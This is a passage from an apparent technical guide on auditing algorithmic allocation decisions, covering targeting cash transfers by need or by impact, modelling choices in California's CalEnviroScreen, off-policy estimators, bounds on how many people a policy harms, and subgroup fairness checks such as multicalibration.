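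Very high coverage is expensive when information is imperfect. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 19 countries, home to 43% of the world's poor, and estimates that cutting the poverty rate there from 13% to 1% through direct transfers would cost $149 billion a year. That is 5.4 times the corresponding fall in the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. Even so, this imperfect targeting would cost only 21% as much as paying everyone a basic income.

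### When the people who gain most are not the poorest

A programme scores well on coverage if it reaches people in need, even if the help does little for them. A rule that maximises total benefit instead selects the people who would gain most, who may not be the worst-off. Ranking homeless people by risk favours the first aim, and ranking them by expected improvement favours the second. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured the conflict between these aims in a large experiment in rural western Kenya.

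The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave households with thatched roofs about $1,000 each, or 75% of average yearly household spending. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive transfers, and the analysis covers 4,749 eligible households. A machine-learning method used 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock, to predict how poor each household would be without a transfer and how much it would gain from one. The researchers compared the half predicted to be poorest per person without a transfer (the most deprived) with the half predicted to gain the most (the most impacted).

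| Outcome | Level without a transfer: most deprived half against most impacted half | Gain from a transfer: most impacted half against most deprived half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 45% lower | 64% larger |
| Assets | 84% lower | 22% larger |
| Income | 47% lower | 19% larger |

The differences in poverty are well established, but the differences in gains are less certain. The researchers' preferred 95% confidence intervals for the difference in gains include zero for all three outcomes. A separate test gave clear evidence that gains in consumption vary, but no such clear evidence for assets or income.

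Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and gain. Larger households were better off to begin with and gained more from the same sum, perhaps because they had more working-age adults. Households headed by widows or with few working-age adults tended to gain less. Choosing recipients by expected gain would therefore tend to pass over people who lack the labour, credit or market access to invest money profitably, and that lack may be part of the reason they are poor.

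Haushofer and colleagues also asked whom a planner would choose under different degrees of inequality aversion. They scored each person's outcome y as (1 − e^(−ay))/a, where a larger a gives more priority to people with less. At a = 0.001, close to laboratory estimates from Nairobi, when the outcome was consumption, 92% of the households the planner would choose were in the most impacted half and only 29% were in the most deprived half. Choosing the whole of the most deprived half became better than choosing the whole of the most impacted half only when a reached 0.010 to 0.012. Someone that averse to risk would accept a guaranteed $36 to $38 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

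A rough calculation from the group averages makes the choice between the two halves look closer. With Atkinson's weights, the most impacted half's 64% larger gain in consumption outweighs the difference in starting levels only if ε is below about 0.83. At OMB's default of 1.4, the most deprived half would come out ahead. This calculation treats everyone in a half as equally poor, whereas the researchers worked household by household. They report that their range of a includes curvature equivalent to ε = 1, where they still favour the most impacted half but the rough calculation favours the most deprived. The answer therefore depends on details that an auditor should recompute before relying on it.

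In villages without transfers, the researchers could observe which households were actually in the poorer half by consumption. Selecting households by predicted deprivation reached 63% of this poorer half, while the planner's choice at a = 0.001 reached 44%, less than the 50% expected from a lottery.

Whether targeting the most deprived people conflicts with targeting the most impacted depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the most impacted half. On total food consumption, the most impacted half gained about twice as much as the most deprived half. The prediction method also matters, because ordinary regression predicted gains more than double those that the group it selected actually made.

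The study tested one large payment and followed households for less than three years after transfers began. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting by gain may deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that the poorest may need longer support or a different kind of help. An organisation that selects by gain should therefore say what it will offer the people it passes over.

### How modelling choices change who counts as disadvantaged

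Coverage also depends on who counts as worst-off, and sometimes there is no directly measurable outcome for deciding this. California faces this problem with CalEnviroScreen, a public tool that ranks about 8,000 neighbourhoods by pollution and social vulnerability. The state designates the top 25%, where about 10 million people live, as disadvantaged communities and reserves a quarter of the proceeds from its carbon permit market for them.

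Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt version 4.0 of the tool from its documentation and reproduced every designation. They then changed how the tool scaled its 21 variables, how it combined them and which health measures it included. Across these plausible versions, 16.1% of neighbourhoods could gain or lose designation. A neighbourhood at the 75th percentile, the cutoff for funding, could move by 44 percentile ranks.

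Two of the choices seem purely technical but can change which neighbourhoods qualify. CalEnviroScreen converts each variable to a percentile rank, which hides extremes. The 80th and 99th percentiles are typically 2.6 standard deviations apart and the 60th and 80th only 0.6, but the tool treats the two gaps as nearly equal. It also multiplies a pollution score by a population score. A neighbourhood scoring 9.2 and 4.3 gets 39.6 and misses the cut-off, while one scoring 6.5 and 6.1 gets 39.7 and qualifies. Averaging the two scores would rank the first neighbourhood higher.

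Huynh and colleagues estimated the effect of designation on funding by comparing neighbourhoods just above and just below the cut-off in the previous version, 3.0. Designation raised funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%), or $2.08 billion over four years across 2,007 neighbourhoods. Another 400 neighbourhoods would have qualified under the researchers' alternative model and received an estimated $632 million more. *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), the published version of the audit, gives the same main funding estimate. Version 4.0 has since been replaced, according to the news site Piedmont Exedra, so the audit may not describe current designations.

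No version was better for every disadvantaged group. The alternative model favoured neighbourhoods with more people of colour in poverty but designated fewer people of colour overall. Adding cancer and kidney disease, which seems sensible for a measure of vulnerability to pollution, would remove the designation from some neighbourhoods with large Black populations because it dilutes the effect of low birthweight. The tool measures respiratory health by emergency visits for asthma, which can understate illness among immigrants who use emergency rooms less. Replacing that measure with survey data on chronic lung disease made designation more common in neighbourhoods where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

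This freedom also allows manipulation. By searching over different ways to scale and combine the data, and different health measures and weights, the researchers could raise the number of designated neighbourhoods in one political party's districts by up to 39%, or reduce it by up to 34%.

An auditor can calculate coverage under several defensible definitions of "worst-off", chosen before anyone sees who gains. The strongest evidence of a failure is that the recommendation misses people who count as worst-off under every definition. California's environmental agency similarly designates neighbourhoods that qualify under either the current or the previous version of its screening tool, which reduces the share whose status depends on modelling choices by 40.7%. Huynh and colleagues calculate that adding one more model would bring in about 10% more neighbourhoods. If the earmarked fund stayed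 the same size, the average neighbourhood's share would fall by about 9%.

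## Estimating whom a recommendation would make worse off

Coverage measures how many of the worst-off people a recommendation would reach, but not how it would affect them. To estimate those effects in advance, an auditor has to use records of earlier decisions, many of which differ from the ones the model now proposes. Under fairly demanding conditions, these records can show how a group would fare on average. But neither the records nor a perfect experiment can show exactly how many people in the group would be made worse off.

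### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a health service follows up each patient with either a nurse's visit or a phone call. Each patient then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result after a visit, and Y(0), the result after a call. The effect of a visit on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient gets only one kind of follow-up. An auditor can still estimate average effects under three conditions, which Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, also assumes:

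- Unconfoundedness: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, X, the choice of follow-up is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Random assignment guarantees this. In ordinary records it holds only if X includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result.
- Overlap: patients with any given characteristics had some chance of each kind of follow-up.
- No interference: a patient's result depends on their own follow-up and not on anyone else's.

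Here are invented records for 100 remote patients:

| Illness | Patients | Visits | Recovered after a visit | Recovered after a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 20 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Mild | 50 | 10 | 9 of 10 | 36 of 40 |

Visits raised recovery from 30% to 50% among severe patients and made no difference among mild patients. They look harmful in the overall figures, where 58% of patients recovered after a visit and 78% after a call, because the nurses mostly visited severe cases.

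### The value of a policy for one group

A policy's value for a group is the average outcome its members would have if everyone got what the policy recommends. Estimating this from decisions made under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. The inverse-propensity estimator uses only the people whose past treatment matches the recommendation, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to get it:

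value = (1/n) × Σ matchᵢ × Yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers all n people in the group. Matchᵢ is 1 if person i got what the policy recommends and 0 otherwise. The propensity, pᵢ, is the probability that someone with person i's characteristics would get what the policy recommends.

The group's estimated recovery rate if everyone were visited is 70%. A severe patient had an 80% chance of a visit, so each recovery after a visit counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25. A mild patient had a 20% chance, so each recovery counts as 5. The estimate is therefore (20 × 1.25 + 9 × 5)/100. The same method gives 60% for calling everyone, so visits would raise the group's recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

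The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction, mᵢ, of each person's outcome under the recommendation, and uses the records to correct it:

value = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + matchᵢ × (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ]

Suppose the model correctly predicts 90% recovery for mild patients but predicts 60% for severe patients, whose true rate is 50%. Its average prediction is 75%. Of the 40 severe patients who had visits, 4 fewer recovered than predicted, which scales up to 5 fewer among all 50. Subtracting these 5 from the predicted recoveries lowers the estimate to the correct 70%.

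The doubly robust estimator also gives 70% if the predictions are right but the auditor wrongly assumes that every patient had an even chance of a visit, while the inverse-propensity estimator gives 58%. If both the predictions and the propensities are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is also wrong, at 67% in this example.

An auditor assesses a group by averaging over its members only and subtracting the group's value under the baseline. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses doubly robust estimates for the difference in reward between two groups, because predictions alone can be highly biased when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. A large total sample doesn't make up for a small group. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), part of the error bound depends on the number of people in each group.

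A group's past results can differ from its results under a new policy, and the two are easy to confuse. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Waymark, which coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The system learned from 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. The researchers estimated the value of the whole policy, but their main subgroup table gives average results under past decisions, which they present as descriptive. For example, the average was −0.184 for women and −0.195 for men, with unplanned hospital use counted as negative. A supplementary chart summarises estimated policy values by subgroup, but an audit would need those estimates in the main results, with tests of the differences.

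The same paper reports that unplanned hospital use followed 1.82% of all decisions but 1.15% of those that a risk model rated as safe. This shows that the model can identify low-risk situations, but not that following the recommendations would prevent any hospital visits, because the model uses only the patient's situation, not the coordinator's action, to predict risk.

### Where the estimates break down

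The effects of a recommendation are hardest to estimate for people whom an institution has rarely helped. Suppose nurses had visited only one of the 50 mild patients. The inverse-propensity estimator would count that patient's result 50 times, so the estimate for the whole group would be 75% if the patient recovered and 25% if not. The doubly robust estimate would also differ by 50 percentage points between those two outcomes. If nurses had visited no mild patients, any estimate of how visits affect them would come entirely from the model's assumptions.

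An auditor can see how much an estimate depends on assumptions by recalculating it without them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes Charles Manski's 1990 analysis. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the average under an option is lowest if everyone who did not get that option would have scored 0, and highest if they would all have scored 1. The width of this range equals the share of people who did not get the option. Half of the 100 patients had visits and 58% of those recovered, so the recovery rate if all of them had visits must be between 29% and 79%. If only 2% of a group had had a visit, the range would be 98 percentage points wide. An auditor who reports this range next to the estimate shows readers how little direct evidence there is about that group.

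Missing outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose the service visits 100 patients but records recovery only for the 60 who attend a check-up, and 48 of them have recovered. The recorded rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Giving more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely attend solves the problem only if attendance depends solely on recorded characteristics. If patients stay away because they are too ill to travel, reweighting the recorded cases will not reveal this. Kallus makes the same distinction about people missing from an experiment.

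Interference can mislead even a randomised experiment. Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and exactly 100 vacancies. A programme counsels a random half of the jobseekers, and 60 of them find work, compared with 40 of the others. Counselling seems to raise employment by 20 percentage points, but if employers offer no more jobs, counselling everyone would still leave 100 people without work. Some of the jobseekers who weren't counselled missed out on jobs they would otherwise have got. Randomising whole towns can reveal this if the towns have separate labour markets. An optimiser that allocates a fixed number of appointments or beds often creates interference, because giving one group priority makes another wait longer.

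### An audit of the whole distribution

A group's average does not show how inequality changes. Kasy and Abebe give a procedure for estimating how a change of algorithm would affect any chosen measure of welfare or inequality. It begins with normative choices about which outcome matters to the people affected, which measure to apply to it, and which population to include. They suggest reporting the effect on every percentile by default, and note that the relevant population often includes many more people than the algorithm handles.

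The auditor next calculates an influence function, which approximates how the measure would change if slightly more people had a particular outcome. For the variance, the function's value for a person with outcome y is (y − mean)² − variance, so adding people far from the average increases inequality. For the gap between two groups' averages, each person's outcome is divided by their group's share of the population and counted as positive for one group and negative for the other.

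The auditor then estimates how the algorithm's decision changes each person's influence-function value, given their characteristics. This step needs the usual assumptions of unconfoundedness and overlap. Next, the auditor calculates each person's change in assignment, which is their probability of selection under the new algorithm minus their probability under the baseline. To get the distributional impact, the auditor multiplies each person's estimated effect by their change in assignment, averages the products, and scales the result by the share of the population that the algorithm covers.

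Suppose half the population lives in remote areas and half in town, and a visit raises everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. A new plan cuts each remote resident's chance of a visit by 10 points and raises each town resident's by 10. The measure is the remote recovery rate minus the town rate. Because each group is half the population, a visit changes the influence-function value by +0.4 for a remote resident and −0.4 for a town resident. Multiplying these values by the changes in assignment, −0.1 and +0.1, gives −0.04 for everyone. The plan would therefore leave remote residents another 4 points behind. If the algorithm covered only a quarter of each group, the change would be 1 point.

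This calculation is exact for a gap between averages. For the variance or a percentile, it is an approximation that, like the fixed welfare weights used in benefit-cost analysis, suits small changes. If a recommendation would change many people's treatment, the auditor should estimate the whole new distribution instead.

Kasy and Abebe applied these ideas to the COMPAS scores. The outcome was days in jail, and the decision was a score above 4. The recorded characteristics were race, sex, age, juvenile and adult criminal history, and the seriousness of the charge. They estimated the effects with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups of people who respond differently.

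| Scores | Share flagged, Black / White | Black–White gap in mean jail time | Interquartile range of jail time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted by race | 49% / 47% | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual | 59% / 35% | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 52% / 40% | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

Perfect prediction achieves predictive parity, but it leaves a racial gap in mean jail time of about 23 days, compared with 12 under the adjusted scores. It also makes jail time much more unequal between individuals than the actual scores do, more than doubling the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

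These figures depend on unconfoundedness, which could easily fail here. Suppose COMPAS gave higher scores to defendants with unstable housing, and judges held those defendants longer because of their housing. The estimate would then include that extra jail time in the score's effect.

Overlap may also be weak in the last row of the table. Perfect prediction gives a score of 10 to everyone who went on to reoffend and 1 to everyone else, but few defendants with short records are likely to have actually received a 10. The simulation also assumes that judges would respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

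### When a group gains and many of its members lose

A percentile shows how many people are at each level but not whether they are the same people as before. To find out how many people a recommendation makes worse off, an auditor needs the fraction negatively affected. Kallus shows that data almost never determine this fraction exactly, but do put bounds on it.

Take an outcome that either succeeds or fails, such as finding work within a year. Let μ₀ be the success rate under the baseline, μ₁ the success rate under the recommendation, and h the share of people who would succeed only under the baseline. Everyone belongs in one of four cells:

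| | Succeeds under the recommendation | Fails under the recommendation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds under the baseline | Unaffected | Harmed (h) | μ₀ |
| Fails under the baseline | Helped | Unaffected | 1 − μ₀ |
| Total | μ₁ | 1 − μ₁ | 1 |

An experiment gives the totals but not the cells. Only people who would succeed under the baseline can be harmed, so h cannot exceed μ₀. The same people fail under the recommendation, so h cannot exceed 1 − μ₁ either. The share helped minus the share harmed equals μ₁ − μ₀, and the share helped cannot be negative, so h must be at least μ₀ − μ₁. Together:

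max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ h ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

Every value in this range is consistent with the totals, so the range cannot be narrowed without further information. If the auditor knows people's characteristics, they can apply the formula within each stratum (a group of people with the same characteristics) and average the results over the strata to get limits for the whole population.

Suppose a subgroup contains 1,000 jobseekers. Half have worked recently, and half have been out of work for years. A model recommends replacing the present employment scheme with a new one:

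| People | Success under the baseline | Success under the recommendation | Average effect | Share harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked recently | 90% | 70% | −20 points | 20% to 30% |
| Long out of work | 10% | 50% | +40 points | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, using the strata | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 10% to 20% |
| Everyone, ignoring the strata | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 0% to 40% |

The subgroup gains 10 points on average, yet between 100 and 200 of its members would lose a job they would otherwise have had. An auditor who ignored employment history could only place that number between 0 and 400. Repeating the experiment with a million people would not narrow either range. To narrow them, the auditor would need characteristics that better predict how each person would fare.

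The lower limit of 10% is the average loss among people who worked recently, multiplied by their share of the subgroup. Calculating it therefore requires only the assumptions needed to estimate average effects, and it identifies a set of people to investigate. If the service kept the old scheme for recent workers and used the new one for everyone else, the average gain would double to 20 points, and the share harmed would be between 0% and 5%.

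In this example, the stratum that loses on average is the better-off one. The fraction negatively affected counts a loss the same way whoever suffers it, so a high figure does not show that a recommendation hurts the worst-off. An auditor should also calculate the fraction for people with low expected outcomes under the baseline. Here, at most 10% of the long-term unemployed lose out, and the group gains 40 points on average.

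In practice the auditor has to estimate success rates in many small strata, often with machine learning. Putting those estimates straight into the formula carries their errors into the limits. Kallus gives a doubly robust version that is much less sensitive to such errors. If some of its models are wrong, the estimated range can be wider than necessary but, apart from sampling error, still contains the true fraction.

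### The average effect on the worst-affected

The fraction negatively affected does not measure how much people lose. Another measure, which economists call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average effect on the worst-affected 10% or 20% of people. These are the people whose outcomes worsen most, and they may have been well off to begin with.

In the jobseeker example, a person who loses a job has an effect of −1. If 200 people lose jobs, the average effect on the worst-affected 20% is −1. If only 100 do, it is −0.5. An auditor who knew only the average effect in each stratum would estimate it as −0.2, the average for people who worked recently. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves that the true effect on the worst-affected group is always at least as bad as the one calculated from stratum averages, because gains and losses within a stratum partly cancel out.

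Another of Kallus's examples shows that the true figure can be far worse. Suppose incomes follow the same normal distribution under the baseline and the recommendation. If everyone keeps the same income rank, nobody gains or loses. If people's two incomes are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 standard deviations of income on average, and if the ranking reverses, they lose about 3.5. An experiment that compares the two distributions would give the same result in all three cases.

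Kallus tested both measures on data from a large French experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people to standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from private companies. He estimated that replacing the private programme with the public one would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). A policymaker might accept that switch, especially if it saved money.

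Using characteristics such as age, education, work experience and region, Kallus found that the average effect on the worst-affected 56% was negative at 90% confidence. That 56% includes people the change would not affect and some it would help. At most about a quarter of people could lose a job because of the change, since only about a quarter found work under the private programme. When Kallus used only age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region, he found no significant sign of harm. An auditor who checks only a few characteristics can therefore miss a loss that other characteristics would reveal.

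In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus used the same data to estimate the fraction of people negatively affected. For a change from private to public counselling, the lower limit on this fraction was zero when the analysis didn't use people's characteristics. When it did, the lower limit and its confidence bound were both above zero, which is evidence that some people would miss out on a job because of the change. The analysis cannot identify those people individually.

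### Narrower ranges and the assumptions behind them

Later work narrows these ranges by adding assumptions about how a person's two potential outcomes are related. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, ask experts for a plausible range for the correlation between the two outcomes. If the correlation is not negative in any stratum, meaning that people who would do well under the baseline are at least as likely as others to do well under the recommendation, the share harmed in each stratum is at most μ₀(1 − μ₁). In the jobseeker example, this cuts the upper limit from 20% to 16%.

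Wu and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, 38% of whom had a catheter threaded into an artery of the lung within a day of admission. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they estimated that the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by 5.5 percentage points, and that between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients would die with the catheter but survive without it. Assuming a non-negative correlation lowers the upper limit to 20.7%. The patients were not in a randomised trial, so all the figures also depend on the assumption that the recorded characteristics account for the doctors' choices.

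A non-negative correlation is plausible when general health largely determines survival. It is less plausible when a programme helps people who would struggle without it but hinders those who would manage alone. Compulsory counselling, for example, might help some jobseekers but take time from those who already have good contacts. Assuming a non-negative correlation rules out much of this pattern in advance, so the report should also include the wider limits.

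Several trials together can sometimes produce a single figure. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that two probabilities are the same in every trial: the chance that someone who would fail without the treatment succeeds with it (a), and the chance that someone who would succeed without it still succeeds with it (b). Each trial then gives one equation:

μ₁ = (1 − μ₀) × a + μ₀ × b

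If success rates without the treatment differ between trials, two equations are enough to find a and b. If the two kinds of jobseeker had been in separate trials, the equations would be 0.7 = 0.1a + 0.9b and 0.5 = 0.9a + 0.1b, which give a = 0.475 and b = 0.725. The share harmed would be 24.75% in the first trial and 2.75% in the second, or 13.75% overall.

That precision depends entirely on the assumption, which fails if the trials differ in treatment quality or in a trait that affects how people respond. With three or more trials, an auditor can check whether the same a and b fit all of them, although a good fit does not prove the assumption. Splitting one trial at random does not help, because both halves have the same success rate without the treatment.

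For outcomes such as income, the auditor can compare the share of people below each level under the baseline with the share under the recommendation. If 20% of people are below the poverty line under the baseline and 30% would be below it under the recommendation, at least 10% of people would lose income. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to separate harm that a treatment causes directly from harm that it causes through an intermediate step, such as a drug's side effects.

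In one example, the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but each person's gain from the other effect makes up for the loss, so nobody is worse off overall. If an institution changed the intermediate step, losses hidden by the overall figure could appear. The method requires that no unrecorded factor influences both the intermediate step and the outcome, and random assignment of the treatment does not guarantee this.

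### Should an auditor count individual losses at all?

Some statisticians reject this way of defining harm. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that this definition can rank treatments in a circle. In its invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would leave most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

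Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers expected utility. This definition cannot rank treatments in a circle, and it doesn't depend on how one person's potential outcomes are related. An auditor who instead counts the people made worse off can avoid the circle by comparing every plan with the same baseline. The count still gives a small loss the same weight as a death, so the auditor should also report the size of the losses.

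People also disagree about how to use such a count. In an example from Mueller and Pearl, a drug cuts deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have lived without it. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, consider it a hard question whether these deaths are a reason to refuse men the drug, but argue that women should get it first if supplies are short. They rank people by average gain divided by the largest share who could be harmed, given the data. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) uses a related rule, which gives a treatment only where the share helped exceeds a set multiple of the share harmed.

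Prioritising groups by a harm-adjusted score can work against the worst-off. In a numerical example from Scauda and colleagues, the best treatment raises one group's success rate from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%. The first group is worse off and gains more, 50 percentage points against 40. But the treatment could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with 5% of the other group. Dividing each group's gain by its maximum harm gives priority scores of 3.3 and 8, so a planner using these scores would start with the better-off group instead of the worse-off group, which has the larger average gain.

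A limit on total harm also does not control who bears it. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, keep the chance of harming a new person below a chosen level by giving a treatment only when the evidence is strong enough that the person will not be worse off. With data from a randomised experiment, this guarantee holds for samples of any size, even if the prediction model is wrong. With ordinary records, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires either the propensities or the outcome predictions to be right. In both cases, the outcome must be a success or a failure, and new people must come from the same population as the data.

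The guarantee is an average over that whole population. If the limit is 5% and a disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the population, the policy could harm half of the group and still comply, provided it harmed nobody else. An auditor therefore has to estimate the share harmed within each group, even when the overall share is within the limit.

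## Choosing and testing subgroups, with and without group data

An auditor has to decide which groups to examine before estimating the share harmed within each one. The auditor can choose some, such as disabled people or remote residents, based on the law and known barriers to access. Combinations of characteristics are harder to choose because there are a great many and most contain few people. Many institutions also have no record of the characteristics that define the groups.

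### A rule that passes by race and by sex

Suppose a training programme gives places to 400 of its 1,000 applicants:

| | Women | Men | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| White | 120 of 200 | 160 of 500 | 280 of 700 (40%) |
| Total | 120 of 300 (40%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Black and White applicants had the same selection rate, and so did women and men, yet no Black woman got a place. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case with four groups of equal size. A rule that selects every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else, selects half of each race and half of each sex. Such patterns can arise unintentionally, as the researchers found similar ones in models they trained on real data with standard methods.

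An auditor can easily check four groups, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 full combinations, and in a population of 100,000 the average combination contains fewer than 100 people. If the auditor also counts groups defined by only some of the characteristics, such as all disabled women, the total rises to 59,048 groups.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues use a learning algorithm to search for the mistreated group. The auditor trains a model to predict the decisions from protected characteristics alone. If every group defined by those characteristics has the same selection rate, the model can do no better than guessing the same decision for everyone. In the training programme, guessing that nobody gets a place is right for 60% of applicants. Guessing that only Black men and White women get places is right for 68%, so the decisions depend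 on race and sex in combination.

To find the worst-treated group, the auditor gives each person a score equal to their decision (1 or 0) minus the overall selection rate. Here that is +0.6 for each successful applicant and −0.4 for each rejected one. The algorithm then looks for the group whose total is furthest from zero. Black women have a total of −40, which is 0.04 per applicant in absolute terms. That figure equals the group's share of the population (10%) multiplied by the gap in its selection rate (40 percentage points). A rule passes if, for every group on the list:

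share of the population in the group × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

Here γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. To compare false positive rates instead, the auditor runs the same search on people with Y = 0.

The paper proves that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem, even when the groups are simple combinations of characteristics. Under standard assumptions, no fast method always solves that problem. In practice, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often do well enough. If the search finds a mistreated group, the auditor can confirm the gap by calculating that group's rate on fresh data. A search that finds nothing may have missed a mistreated group.

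Multiplying by the group's size can also understate severe harm to small groups. In the training programme, White men make up half of the applicants and have a selection rate 8 points below the average, so they also score 0.04. The complete exclusion of 100 Black women therefore scores the same as an 8-point shortfall among 500 White men, and with γ at 0.05 the programme would pass. Kearns and colleagues have a good statistical reason for the weighting, since nobody can estimate rates reliably in tiny groups. An auditor concerned with the worst-off should still report each group's gap and size separately.

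The researchers tested their approach on 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They considered every group that could be defined by a weighted score of 18 characteristics, mostly about race. An auditing algorithm looked for the group with the most unusual false positive rate, a learning algorithm retrained the model with a penalty for that gap, and the two steps repeated. The resulting models ranged from a 12% error rate with a fairness violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no violation that the auditing algorithm could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong about 30% of the time. These figures come from the training data, so the models might do worse on new communities.

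### The multicalibration loop

Equalising error rates can harm people when groups differ in risk, as in the diabetes example, and doing it for thousands of groups does not remove that problem. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask for accurate scores instead. Their condition, multicalibration, requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group on a list, including combinations such as older women. The procedure is a loop:

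1. Give everyone a prediction of 50%.
2. Choose a group from the list and a narrow band of scores, and take the group's members whose predictions are in that band. Skip the band if it contains too few of them.
3. Compare their average prediction with the share who actually had the outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the predictions of all these members by the difference.
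5. Continue until a full pass through every group and band changes nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people divide equally into four groups. The illness rate is 70% among older remote residents, 30% among younger remote residents, 30% among older town residents and 70% among younger town residents. The list contains remote, town, older, younger and older remote residents. Everyone starts at 50%, which is correct on average for each of the first four groups, so the loop changes nothing until it reaches the fifth:

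| Group checked, at a prediction of 50% | Members still at 50% | Actual rate | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older remote | Older remote | 70% | 70% |
| Remote | Younger remote | 30% | 30% |
| Older | Older town | 30% | 30% |
| Younger | Younger town | 70% | 70% |

Adding one intersection to the list was enough to correct the predictions for all four. Without it, the loop would have stopped immediately and left everyone's prediction at 50%.

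The loop always ends because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Shifting the predictions for n people by their average error e reduces the total squared error by ne². In the example, each correction removes 250 × 0.2² = 10 from a starting total of 40. With real data, the auditor can only estimate the rates, and each check depends on earlier corrections, so repeated checks on one sample could fit chance patterns in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to the checks, a technique from data privacy.

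The loop can also start from an existing model's predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this loses almost no accuracy, and that corrections that change the predictions a lot make them more accurate, so an organisation has little reason to refuse. But the guarantee covers only the recorded outcome, so a multicalibrated version of the care-management algorithm would still understate how ill Black patients were. It also means little if the records contain too few characteristics to distinguish people within a group.

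### Why the list of groups has to be limited

Every imperfect model badly treats the people it gets wrong, and those people can be defined as a group afterwards. Kearns and colleagues point out that nobody can demand fairness for groups defined this way, because only a perfect model could provide it.

Suppose a bank gives each borrower in a set a 60% chance of repaying, and 80% of them repay. The bank may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether a reasonably simple rule, such as a combination of four recorded characteristics, could have picked out these borrowers from the information available beforehand. If so, the bank should have predicted their repayment rate correctly.

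The groups also need a minimum size, which affects the data required much more than the number of groups does. The sample size in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 roughly doubles it. The sample size is also proportional to the minimum share of the population in each group, raised to the power −3/2, so lowering that share from 10% to 1% multiplies the sample by about 32.

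Before seeing any results, an auditor can draw up a short list of groups based on the law, interviews and the features of the objective that disadvantage people. The auditor can then search half of the data for other groups and use the other half to test any they find.

### How many people a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. To compare two rates in groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

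n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the gap between them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the power.

| True rates | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
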